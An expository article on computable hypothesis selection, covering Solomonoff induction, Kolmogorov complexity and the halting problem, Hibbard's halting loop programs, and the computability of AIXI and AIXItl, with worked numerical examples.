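# Computable hypothesis selection: finding the best halting program for an agent's history

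## Programs as explanations of an agent's history

Computable hypothesis selection is the problem of using a procedure that a computer could carry out to pick the program that best explains what an agent has observed. It belongs both to the theory of inductive inference, the study of how to predict future observations from a finite number of past ones, and to algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures an object by the length of the programs that produce it. Programs are appealing as hypotheses because a programming language can express almost any theory precise enough to test. However, some programs never finish running, and no general method can determine which ones.

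The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) giving each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the length of the input a universal computer needs to print it. That paper contained few rigorous results. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, with supplying the exact mathematical framework in 1970 and 1971.

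### The agent and its history

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets observations back, whether a person, an animal or a self-driving car. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent sends one action to the environment, and the environment returns one observation, with both coming from finite sets of possibilities. After t steps the record is

h = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

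and this record is the history. When Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, applies the scheme to a car, the action is driving down a street and the observation is a diner on the right. The agent has no view of the machinery behind its observations. It has h, and whatever it can infer from h.

A hypothesis is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, or probabilities for observations. It is judged only on the observations, since the actions come from the agent. A deterministic program outputs exactly one observation at each step, so it either reproduces the observations in the history h or fails. A stochastic program outputs probabilities, and its likelihood, written P(h|q), is the probability it gives to all the observations in h together.

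Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has an example small enough to do by hand. There are two actions, a and b, and two observations, 0 and 1. The history is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1): the agent did a and saw 1, did a again and saw 0, then did b and saw 1. Let q be a program with no memory that ignores the actions and gives 1 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2 at every step. Its likelihood is the product of three numbers:

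P(h|q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128

The 2015 book adds a competing program with two internal states, whose probabilities depend on both its current state and the agent's action. It can produce the observations 1, 0, 1 along two routes. On the first, it stays in its starting state for two steps and then moves to the other state, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. On the second, it moves to the other state, returns and moves there again, with probability 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2. The routes are mutually exclusive, so the total likelihood is 0.024 + 0.2 = 0.224.

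So the rival fits the history better, by a factor of 1.75, but it is a larger program. It needs a table of sixteen transition probabilities where q needs a single number, which seems like a lot for only three observations. To decide whether the better fit justifies the larger size, we need a way to measure a program's size.

### Machines, and programs that never answer

Measuring a program's length requires a fixed language, and the theory uses one based on Turing machines, the abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or halts the machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a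 person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain the thesis for non-specialists in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. Similarly, an ordinary computer can run different software on the same hardware. For a fixed universal machine U, a program q is a string of bits that U can run, and |q| is its length in bits. A stochastic hypothesis is a program that makes U compute probabilities.

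The length of the shortest program for a sequence depends on the choice of U. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes this length by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg points out that someone who chooses the two machines after seeing the sequence can make the difference as large as they like.

The difficulty is that some programs run forever, the simplest being an instruction that repeats itself. Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable: no program can take an arbitrary program and input and always determine correctly whether the run will end. Suppose such a tester existed. Then one could write a program g that runs the tester on g itself and does the opposite of what it outputs, looping forever if the output is "halts" and stopping at once if it is "runs forever". Either output is wrong about g, so no such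 tester can exist.

Many individual programs are still easy to classify as halting or not. Anyone can prove that a program halts by running it until it stops. But no amount of running can prove that a program never halts, because one that has run for a billion steps may still stop on the next.

An agent comparing hypotheses may try a short program that reproduces the first two observations in h immediately, then keeps running without producing the third. The program could be a compact and correct theory that needs a long calculation, or it could run forever without producing another observation. Hibbard describes the same problem in computing the Kolmogorov complexity K(h), the length of the shortest program that reproduces the history. If a search has found one program that works but a shorter one is still running, there is no way to tell whether the search is finished.

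A hypothesis must halt on the history h, meaning that it finishes computing its output, or its probability, for every step of h. This is a weaker requirement than halting on every input. A program that finishes each of the first thousand steps but runs forever on the next one still halts on a history of length one thousand.

### Weights for programs

Before any data arrive, the length prior gives each program q the weight 2^(-|q|), so every extra bit halves the weight. Because the weight shrinks with length but never reaches zero, the prior partly follows both Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits, and the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, give the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce it with probability 2^(-100), about one in 10^30,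 the same as any other string of that length. Yet anyone who saw it would suspect a simple process, and a short program does print it.

There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n. If every string counted as a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Restricting the programs to a prefix-free set, in which no program is the beginning of another, keeps the sum finite. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, but 0 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01 and a machine that has read the 0 cannot determine whether the program has ended.

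The weights of a prefix-free set of programs sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. If each bit fed to the machine is chosen by a fair coin flip, the probability that the input begins with a particular program q is 2^(-|q|). The input cannot begin with two different programs, because one would then be a prefix of the other. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so their sum cannot exceed 1. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The sum can be less than 1 when some sequences of flips never begin with a valid program.

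### One program or all of them

Bayes' rule combines the prior weight with the likelihood:

P(q|h) = P(h|q) × 2^(-|q|) / P(h)

The denominator is the same for every program, so we can ignore it when comparing programs. The numerator, P(h|q) × 2^(-|q|), is the score of q on the history.

One way an agent can use the scores is selection, which means finding the program with the highest score and predicting with that program alone. Hibbard defines the agent's model of its environment this way. If all the candidates are deterministic, every likelihood is 0 or 1, and selection picks the shortest program that reproduces the history. The selected program may not be the one that generated the data. A stochastic source can produce an unrepresentative run, and another program will then score higher for a while.

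A mixture keeps everybody in. It adds up the scores of all programs,

ξ(h) = Σ_q P(h|q) × 2^(-|q|)

and predicts the next observation by comparing the totals for the possible continuations of h. Each program in effect votes, with a weight that reflects its length and its record so far.

Solomonoff's mixture is the best-known case. For a string of observations x, in a setting without actions, it is

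M(x) = Σ 2^(-|q|), summed over all minimal programs q whose output on U begins with x

where "minimal" means that cutting any bits off the end of q would stop it from printing x. In the coin-flip picture, M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits will print something that starts with x. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, later carried the sum over to agents by giving each program the agent's actions as input.

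A sum over deterministic programs can give graded predictions, even though each program's predictions are definite. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Each of the two possible arrangements is definite, but a person who gives 60 percent credence to the one with the cat behind the first door will expect to find a cat there with probability 0.6.

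The halting problem affects both methods. As Hutter and colleagues explain for a close relative of M, nobody can compute the sum exactly, because nobody can tell which programs will eventually contribute to it. A computer can only approach the value from below, adding each program's weight once that program produces the required output. Selection needs one program rather than an infinite sum, but it faces the same problem because a program that is still running may be the one with the highest score.

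### What "most likely" can mean

People speak loosely of the most likely hypothesis, and the phrase covers at least three different rankings.

Ranking programs by likelihood alone is useless for prediction. The lookup-table program that stores 1, 0, 1 and prints it back has likelihood 1 on Hibbard's history, against 0.128 and 0.224 for the two stochastic programs. No program can have a higher likelihood, though others may tie, and every other history also has a lookup table with likelihood 1. But a lookup table only stores observations and captures no pattern in them. A table that stores 1, 0, 1, 0 and one that stores 1, 0, 1, 1 both fit the first three observations perfectly but predict different fourth observations, and likelihood gives no reason to prefer either.

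Multiplying the likelihood by the length prior penalizes the lookup table for the data it stores. Measured in bits, a program's total is its length plus -log₂ P(h|q), the penalty for imperfect fit, and the program with the lowest total scores highest. On the three-step history, the memoryless program has a fit penalty of 2.97 bits. The lookup table has no fit penalty but has to store three bits of data, so the two are nearly tied, and the lengths of their fixed parts decide which scores higher. The two-state program has a fit penalty of 2.16 bits, which is 0.81 bits less than the memoryless program's, so it scores lower than the memoryless program if its table makes it even one bit longer.

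More data can favor the memoryless program. Suppose the history runs to 1,000 observations, of which 800 are 1s. The memoryless program's penalty is about 722 bits, while a plain lookup table has to store 1,000 bits. The memoryless program can therefore have up to 278 bits of extra code and still score better, and unlike the table, it also predicts observation 1,001. In this version of the question, programs score better by capturing regularities, and the best program is correspondingly hard to find.

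A third ranking counts computation time as well as length. Suppose two programs both reproduce a history perfectly. One is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, roughly a trillion. The other is 120 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, roughly a thousand. Ranked by length alone, the slow program gets about a million times the weight of the fast one. Levin's Kt complexity adds one bit to a program's length for every doubling of its running time. The slow program then scores 140 bits and the fast one 130, so the fast one ranks higher. Because both programs fit the history equally well, anyone who calls one of them the best explanation has to specify the score used.

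Once the score is fixed, two separate questions remain. The first is whether a best program exists, since with infinitely many candidates the scores might in principle keep rising without any program reaching a maximum. The second is whether a computable learner can find the best program and confirm that it is the best. A learner could find the right program within a few minutes and still search forever, because one shorter candidate is still running and might fit the history.

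## Ranking by length and fit alone

The simplest policy on computation time is to ignore it. The score is then the numerator of Bayes' rule, P(h|q) × 2^(-|q|), and a program that needs a trillion steps to reproduce the history ranks as high as an equally short one that needs ten. Solomonoff's theory works this way. Its defenders accept that no computer can carry out the ranking in full, but they think the score is worth using anyway because it has guarantees that no computable rule can match.

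### A best program exists

The lookup-table program guarantees that some program has the highest score. Its likelihood is 1, so if it is n bits long, it scores 2^(-n). Any longer program scores less than 2^(-n), because its prior weight is smaller and its likelihood can't exceed 1. Only programs of n bits or fewer can score as high as the table or higher. There are finitely many of those, so at least one of them has the highest score.

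Take a history of eight observations, each 0 or 1, and suppose that the instruction to print stored data takes four bits. (No real language is that compact, but small numbers make the counting easy.) The table is then 12 bits long and scores 1/4,096. A 13-bit program can score at most 1/8,192, so the best program has at most 12 bits. There are 8,190 strings of that length or shorter (2 + 4 + ... + 4,096), and the prefix-free rule excludes many of them. Any remaining candidate that never finishes the history scores zero.

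Finding a better program shortens the list. If a 7-bit program reproduces all eight observations, only the 126 strings shorter than seven bits could still beat it. Likewise, a stochastic program whose length and fit penalty total 7.5 bits can lose only to programs of 7 bits or fewer.

The exact weights don't matter much. Any prior works if it gives the table positive weight and its weights have a finite sum, because only finitely many programs can then have a weight greater than the table's score. If programs tie for first place, any fixed convention, such as alphabetical order, can pick one.

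### No algorithm finds it

The obvious method, running all 8,190 candidates and keeping the best, fails because some of them may never halt, and an agent that waits for those will wait forever. A cleverer method might still exist, and ruling it out takes a separate argument.

If we consider only deterministic programs and leave out the actions, the history is just a string x of observations, and the length of the best program is K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x. An algorithm that found the best program for every history would therefore also compute K, which no algorithm can do.

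The proof is based on Berry's paradox, which Bédard (2025) states in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". Some number must fit the phrase, because twenty syllables allow only finitely many descriptions. But the phrase describes that number in nineteen syllables, which contradicts the claim that it cannot be described in twenty or less.

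The version for programs replaces syllables with bits. Suppose some algorithm computes K. A program could then go through all strings in order, shortest first, compute K for each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds m. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have m bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string.

This program consists of a fixed part, which includes the algorithm for K, and the stored number m. One of the codes in Bédard's notes stores m in roughly 2 log₂ m + 1 bits, including a marker for where the number ends. Suppose the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and m is 2,000. Storing m takes 21 bits, so the whole program has 1,021 bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the fixed part is longer, a larger m gives the same contradiction, because the space needed to store m grows far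 more slowly than m. So no algorithm computes K, and none finds the best program for every history.

Letting the algorithm return no answer for some histories helps little. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) proves, for a close variant of K, that an algorithm that never returns a wrong answer can return answers for only finitely many strings.

The halting problem is the only obstacle to computing K. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) points out that K becomes computable with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. In the example, the agent would ask the oracle at most 8,190 questions, run only the programs that halt, and keep the shortest one that prints the history.

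Without an oracle, an agent can still try to prove that particular programs run forever. This often works for simple loops, but the trick with m shows that it has a limit. Given any formal theory of mathematics whose theorems are true, we can write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above m, and then prints that string. This program also consists of a fixed part plus the code for m, so once m is large enough, the theory cannot contain such a proof for any string. This is Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which Bédard describes as Berry's paradox turned into a proof.

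Most long strings have high complexity, as a counting argument shows. According to *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), at least a fraction 1 − 2^(-c) of all n-bit strings have no program more than c bits shorter than the string. For c = 10, that is over 99.9 percent. An agent that watches a million fair coin flips will therefore almost certainly have a nearly optimal program as soon as it writes the lookup table, but it cannot prove this.

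### A search that ends up right

A computer can still keep improving its answer by dovetailing, which means running many programs in turn, a few steps each. The agent starts with the lookup table as its incumbent, the best program found so far. It runs every shorter candidate for one step, then every one for a second step, and so on. Whenever a candidate halts after printing the history, the agent makes it the new incumbent and drops all candidates that are no shorter. A program stuck in a loop uses its share of the time without blocking the others.

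In the eight-observation example, each new incumbent is at least one bit shorter than the one before. Lengths can only fall from twelve bits to one, so the agent can have at most twelve incumbents, counting the table. Every program that prints the history does so after a finite number of steps, and the agent will eventually get that far. So after a finite time, the agent has the best program and never changes its answer again.

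But the agent cannot tell when that time has come. If a computable rule could always correctly identify the final incumbent, anyone could run the search until it did, measure that incumbent and so compute K(x), which is impossible. The limit of twelve doesn't help, because an agent on its fourth incumbent can't tell whether there will be a fifth. At any point it has only an upper bound on K(x). Hibbard gets a definite stopping point by admitting only programs that are certain to halt, but a search over all programs has no such point. The standard term for this is limit-computable, meaning that a computation reaches the right answer after finitely many revisions but may never establish that it has.

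If every stochastic program halts and outputs its likelihood as an exact fraction, the search still settles, because each candidate finishes at most once and the current best can change only when a candidate finishes. However, Solomonoff's theory also allows programs that never finish with an exact value. They keep outputting estimates of a probability, which can rise but never fall, with no indication of how much further they will rise.

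Suppose two such programs, F and G, have equal length and each has a true likelihood of 1/3. F's estimates might be 0.3, 0.333 and 0.33333, and G's might be 0.33, 0.3333 and 0.333333, arriving alternately. Each new estimate is then higher than the other program's latest one, so the ranking changes forever. If G's true likelihood were higher by one part in a trillion, G would eventually stay ranked first, but the estimates available at any finite stage could not distinguish the two cases.

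The search will settle on a program if the agent replaces its incumbent only when a challenger's estimated score is more than 1 percent higher. Each replacement multiplies the leading score by more than 1.01. That score starts at 1/4,096, with the table, and can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 835 replacements. The agent ends up with a program whose true score is within about 1 percent of the best. A smaller tolerance gives a better program but allows more replacements, and with no tolerance the search may never settle. For hypotheses of this kind, the search can guarantee only a nearly best program, even in the limit.

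### How uncomputable the theory is

Solomonoff's mixture raises the same difficulties as selection, to varying degrees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, sorted the parts of the theory by how far each is from being computable. A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. It is limit-computable if the estimates converge but may move in both directions. For quantities beyond these classes, no ordinary program's estimates converge to the true value, and only a machine with some kind of halting oracle can produce estimates that do.

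The mixture M(x) is lower semicomputable, so its estimate only rises as the search finds more programs. Predictions are harder to compute because the probability that the next symbol is 1 is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), which can fall even when both numbers rise. Suppose the programs found so far give M(x) = 0.10 and M(x1) = 0.08, for an estimated probability of 0.8. If the next program found has weight 0.06 and prints x followed by 0, the estimate drops to 0.08/0.16, or 0.5. If another with weight 0.04 then prints x followed by 1, the estimate rises to 0.12/0.20, or 0.6. Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions are limit-computable but that no program can approach them purely from below.

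Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Restricting the mixture to programs that print forever removes this probability but makes the mixture harder to compute. Including a program then requires knowing that every symbol it prints will be followed by another, which amounts to infinitely many halting questions. Leike and Hutter showed that for some universal machines this version is not even limit-computable.

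AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, uses a mixture of this kind to choose actions. It receives a numerical reward with each observation and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all programs that might describe its environment. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two obstacles to computing its choices.

The first problem also came up in F and G. Two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Either would then do, but no finite computation can establish that they are tied. An agent avoids this problem if it settles for an action within a small margin of the best.

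The other obstacle arises when the agent plans over an infinite future. The original definition of expected reward assumes that the environment will keep producing observations forever, so it has the same defect as the cleaner mixture. A definition that adds up rewards one step at a time removes this assumption. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit-computable.

| What the agent wants | Can an ordinary computer converge on it? |
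|---|---|
| The shortest deterministic program for the history | Yes, after finitely many revisions |
| M(x) | Yes, from below |
| Predictions from M | Yes, with estimates that rise and fall |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | No, even if nearly optimal actions are enough |
| Nearly optimal AIXI, step-by-step definition | Yes |

Leike and Hutter use limit-computability as a test for theoretical models. In their view, a model that a regular computer cannot even approximate is useless as a guide to practical work. Selecting the shortest program passes this test, and so do Solomonoff's predictions. The test is lenient because it sets no limit on computing time and doesn't require anyone to know how close the current estimate is.

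### The case for the ideal

Although nobody can complete this ranking, Solomonoff argued in 1997 that it "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted in Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Sterkenburg compares this to the philosophical study of norms for perfectly rational reasoners, which real people cannot meet but can come closer to or further from. Similarly, a designer can limit the number of computation steps and get closer to the ideal by raising the limit as computers improve.

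Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a fuller defense in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They start from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it does with 0. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers.

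Most people would guess 0, because the function that returns its input unchanged fits everything so far. The remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 fits too, but it gives 9 when the input is 0. Experience with other functions cannot decide between the two, because expecting the next function to resemble earlier ones is a prediction of the same sort. Any learner that makes useful predictions must therefore start with a preference that it did not get from data.

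Ebtekar and colleagues prefer programs that are short given everything the learner can already look up. They call this background the learner's information vantage point and model it as an extra tape on the universal machine. The tape might hold, for example, a snapshot of the whole web, so a brief command that fetches a large library from it counts as a short program. They also use the tape to address the worry that program length depends on the choice of machine, because a learner with access to a more suitable machine can keep an interpreter for it on the tape.

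The preference comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about where the data come from. A predictor's loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. A mixture that gives a predictor weight w assigns the data at least w times the probability that the predictor assigns. The mixture's total loss over the whole history therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a predictor with weight 2^(-500), the excess is at most 500 bits, however long the history is.

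Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen this bound. They prove that a predictor can beat the mixture by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the learner lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the machine. A program that contains next year's sports results would easily beat the mixture, but nobody can write it this year. They also prove that no short procedure, even a randomized one, can be expected to generate much of this information. So any predictor that the learner could realistically build does at best slightly better than the mixture. The theorem covers only the mixture, so an agent that predicts with the single best program cannot rely on it.

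An appendix compares the mixture with other limit-computable predictors, which seems fair because the mixture's own predictions are only limit-computable. One of these predictors does much better than the mixture. It approximates the mixture's predictions very closely, constructs a sequence whose next symbol repeatedly has low probability under the mixture, and predicts that sequence.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this rival takes absurdly long to compute. A useful approximation of the mixture can run all programs in parallel, giving each n-bit opening segment of a program a fraction 2^(-n) of the computing time. A predictor with a 20-bit program then gets about a millionth of the time, so the approximation can compete with it after running about a million times as long. Computing the rival, by contrast, requires waiting for even the slowest halting programs of a given length to finish,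 and that wait grows faster than any computable function of the length. If the wait had a computable limit, anyone could solve the halting problem by running each program up to the limit and concluding that those still running would never halt.

Among Turing machines with two symbols and five states, started on a blank tape, the longest run that ever ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Computer scientists call such record running times busy beaver numbers. One six-state machine is known to halt, but only after more steps than a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Ebtekar and colleagues show that an algorithm can gain k bits on the mixture, beyond what its code already contained about the data, only by running for roughly as long as the k-th number in a closely related sequence.

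This is a good reply to the exotic rival, but anyone who wants the mixture's own predictions to a guaranteed precision still faces the same wait. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that the halting problem rules out both a computable version of the universal mixture and any good computable approximation of it.

### What an approximation loses

Neth argues that the usual defenses of Solomonoff's theory undermine each other. Critics object that simplicity depends on the choice of universal machine. An ordinary machine has a shorter program for "0s forever" than for "ten 0s and then 1s forever", but a contrived machine can reverse this order, so a learner using it may expect a 1 after ten 0s. Defenders answer that all versions of the mixture will almost surely agree in the end, given enough data. Critics also object that the mixture is uncomputable, and defenders answer that a computer can approximate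 it.

The approximations may not converge with one another. The full mixtures do because none of them gives zero probability to anything that another gives positive probability. But an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that each computable approximation must give zero probability to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between approximations.

In an extreme example adapted from Neth, one computable predictor treats every sequence as fair coin flips, and another is certain that the sequence is all 0s. If the observations are all 0s, the first gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it a probability of 1, no matter how many observations came before.

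Defenders could accept only approximations that share blind spots. Neth replies that these would converge, but they would all exclude some computable sequences in advance, and the theory's appeal was that it could learn any computable pattern. Defenders could instead hold the uncomputable probabilities as their real beliefs and use the approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that anyone can do this, since a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

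Neth's argument shows that permanent disagreement is possible, but not that two sensible approximations would disagree about data anyone is likely to encounter. The two predictors in the example are hardly serious attempts at Solomonoff's mixture. For agents that act, though, the choice of machine can cause harm even without approximation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proved that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI itself misbehave drastically.

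Sterkenburg makes a simpler objection that seems harder to answer. A predictor has to make its prediction before the next observation arrives, so at some point it must stop approximating and use its current estimate. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the approximation and the rule together form an ordinary computable predictor, which cannot be universal. If no computable rule does, nobody can carry out the method, and calling the ideal approachable is misleading.

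Likewise, a self-driving car selecting a program cannot wait for its incumbent program to become final. It could run only a million rounds of dovetailing per observation, but it would then be a computable learner, with the limitations of one, and would not benefit from the fact that an endless search eventually succeeds.

Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate the ideal" is useful advice. For any computable prediction method, someone could design a universal machine that, within a given limit on computation, emulates only that method. The method would then count as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture. This weakens claims that existing systems approximate the ideal, including the suggestion by Ebtekar and colleagues that leading AI models roughly do.

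Sterkenburg asks why anyone should choose this mixture if computability is no longer required. A plain average over all computable probability distributions also learns every computable pattern. It is uncomputable too, but it reserves no probability for the possibility that the sequence ends.

The time-sharing scheme from the appendix partly answers the objection that the advice is empty, because it is a definite procedure and can compete with any predictor that is both short and fast. But this guarantee is narrower than the original one. A short program that needs 2^40 steps contributes nothing until the agent has run it for that many steps. An agent that must act sooner will act as if the program did not exist, even though its official score does not penalize slow programs.

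## Admitting only programs that are certain to halt

Since an agent with a deadline ignores slow programs, its designer could exclude them at the start and have it search only hypotheses whose evaluation must end. The score is still the likelihood times the length prior. The agent can then find the best program on this restricted list and know that it has found it, though an excluded program might have scored higher.

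### Programs without open-ended loops

Hibbard guarantees halting by restricting the programming language. The hypotheses are finite stochastic loop programs, written in an ordinary procedural language except that arrays can't change size while the program runs, functions can't call themselves, and the number of iterations of a loop must be fixed before it starts. The last rule excludes loops such as "repeat until the answer appears". The language also has a generator of truly random numbers, so a program can output different observations on different runs.

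The rules on arrays and functions limit the program's memory to an amount that a compiler can work out in advance. The rule on loops guarantees that each calculation ends. A compiler can check all three rules by reading the program's text. This is an advantage because in an unrestricted language no algorithm can pick out all the total programs, the ones that halt on every input. However, the rules also exclude some programs that always halt. For example, a programmer would have to rewrite a loop that halves a number until it drops below 1 as a loop with a fixed count.

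A program that is certain to halt may still be very slow. Three nested loops with 2^64 iterations each execute the innermost instruction 2^192 times, or about 6 × 10^57.

Every loop program is equivalent to a Markov decision process, a table that gives the probabilities of the next state and output for each current state and input. But a program with only 20 bits of memory corresponds to a table with over a million states. Hibbard prefers programs because a table has to list every situation separately, while a program can contain a rule once, as a function, and apply it in many situations, much like a scientific law.

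### The proof, and the step that needs halting

Hibbard proves that an agent can compute the most probable loop program for any finite history in finite time. The proof starts with the lookup table, which counts as a loop program because it needs only an array and a counter. As before, the table's score rules out every longer program, so the agent evaluates the finitely many that remain and keeps the best.

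For unrestricted Turing machines, only the last step fails, because a single candidate that loops forever on the history keeps the search from finishing. Hibbard's proof doesn't have to address such programs because the definition of the language excludes them.

A single run of a stochastic program produces only one of its possible outcomes, so the agent has to calculate the likelihood some other way. In the earlier example of Hibbard's two-state program and the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1), the agent can track, for each state, the probability that the program has produced the observations so far and is now in that state. After the first observation, these probabilities are 0.3 for the starting state and 0.5 for the other. After the second, they are 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.56 and 0. After the third, they are 0 and 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.224, and their sum is the likelihood. The agent only has to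 update two numbers at each step, even though the number of routes through the states can double each time.

If each random number has a fixed number of bits, every likelihood is an exact fraction. The agent can then compare any two loop programs in finite time, so the ranking of programs F and G can't keep changing forever here.

Hibbard also considers a mixture over all loop programs. No agent can finish this infinite sum, but an agent can calculate it to any desired precision. For example, an earlier version of the proposition, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, gives each program q the weight 4^(-|q|), so all the strings of n bits together weigh at most 2^(-n). Programs longer than 20 bits then have a total weight of less than one in a million, and an agent that leaves them out makes an error smaller than that. This shortcut doesn't work for Solomonoff's mixture, because a 10-bit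 program that is still running might eventually add about a thousandth to the sum.

Hibbard does not consider the exhaustive search practical, because its computing time grows exponentially with the length of the history. Its value is that it provides a theory an agent could carry out in finite time.

### The finite-universe argument

Hibbard argues that nothing is lost by giving up unlimited memory, because our universe has no unlimited memory either. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, which is about 13.7 billion years. When the universe is a trillion years old, it will be 73 times its present age and the limit will be about 5,300 times higher, which is still below 10^124 bits. Hibbard concludes that an agent in such a world doesn't need a model with an infinite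 tape and can avoid the mathematical difficulties that come with one.

The premise can be disputed, since *Should We Believe in Infinity?* holds that the evidence favors an infinite, flat universe with an unbounded future. But Lloyd's figure covers only the observable part, the source of all an agent's observations. The proposition also doesn't depend on any particular figure, because each loop program has its own memory limit and the language sets no maximum on those limits.

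Halting is decidable in a finite universe, but this doesn't help an agent inside that universe, because the test can require too much time and memory. A computer with 10^120 bits of memory has 2^(10^120) possible memory contents. Testing whether a program of that size halts could mean running it for that many steps, and the step counter alone would fill all 10^120 bits. Banning open-ended loops makes the test unnecessary, but the search still takes too much computation. Hibbard suggests in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent's more serious problems are inaccurate models and too little memory and speed to reason in real time.

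The finite-universe argument also doesn't show that the best loop program is the best program overall, because a language with open-ended loops may describe a finite world more briefly. For example, "find the first number with this property" is a short instruction, but a loop program must also include a limit on how far to search, and the extra bits lower its score.

### Limits on steps and memory

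A designer can also keep an unrestricted language and stop any program that runs for more than t steps. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because the agent can run each candidate for t steps and discard the ones that haven't finished.

The result depends on t. Suppose the only short programs that reproduce the history are the earlier 100-bit program, which needs 2^40 steps, and the 120-bit program, which needs 2^10. Then K^t(x) is 120 with a limit of 2^30 steps and 100 with a limit of 2^40. Raising t never increases K^t(x), which eventually reaches K(x), but no algorithm can always determine when it has. A program keeps its full weight if it finishes by the last permitted step and gets none if it needs even one more.

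A fixed limit on total steps also becomes too small as the history grows. With a limit of 1,000 steps, no program could print a million observations, not even the lookup table. Setting the limit per observation avoids this.

A limit on memory lets the agent prove that some programs never halt. A Turing machine's configuration is the contents of its tape, the position of its head and its internal state, which together determine its next step. With five states, two symbols and 20 cells of tape, there are 5 × 20 × 2^20 = 104,857,600 possible configurations. A machine that runs for more steps than this without leaving those cells must have repeated a configuration. A deterministic machine will then repeat the same steps forever. The agent can therefore run each program until it halts, needs a 21st cell or exceeds that number of steps, one of which must happen.

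Random choices complicate the test. The instruction "flip a coin until it lands heads" returns to the same configuration after every tails, yet it is almost certain to finish, so the agent has to calculate the probability p that it finishes. The first flip ends the loop half the time and otherwise returns the program to its starting point, so p = 1/2 + p/2, which gives p = 1. With finitely many configurations, the agent can always find such probabilities by solving a set of linear equations. Hibbard's earlier version limited memory but allowed open-ended loops, so it could include programs like this one, which the later ban on such loops excludes.

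### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) limited program length and running time to build a computable relative of AIXI, the reward-maximizing agent described earlier. One option was to average over all environment programs that have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. Hutter found the resulting agent disappointing. In chess, it is guaranteed to beat only very poor players, those that search every line of play within t steps.

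AIXItl searches over policies instead, meaning programs that choose actions. In every cycle of action and observation, each policy outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward it will earn in the future, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad policy could win every time by outputting an enormous number. Hutter therefore admits only policies with a proof that their estimates never exceed the true expected reward, which AIXI's full mixture defines. The procedure is as follows:

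1. Generate every string of l_P bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some policy never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any policy longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining policy for up to t steps. A policy that hasn't finished by then gets an estimate of zero.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and return to step 3.

The time limit alone ensures that each cycle ends. The proofs are necessary because the true expected reward is uncomputable, so the agent can't check an estimate by calculating the right answer. They also allow slow hypotheses to count. A policy must finish within t steps, but the expected reward in its proof is an average over all environment programs, however slow. Hutter points out that a high reward can be proved without running the slow programs that contribute to it.

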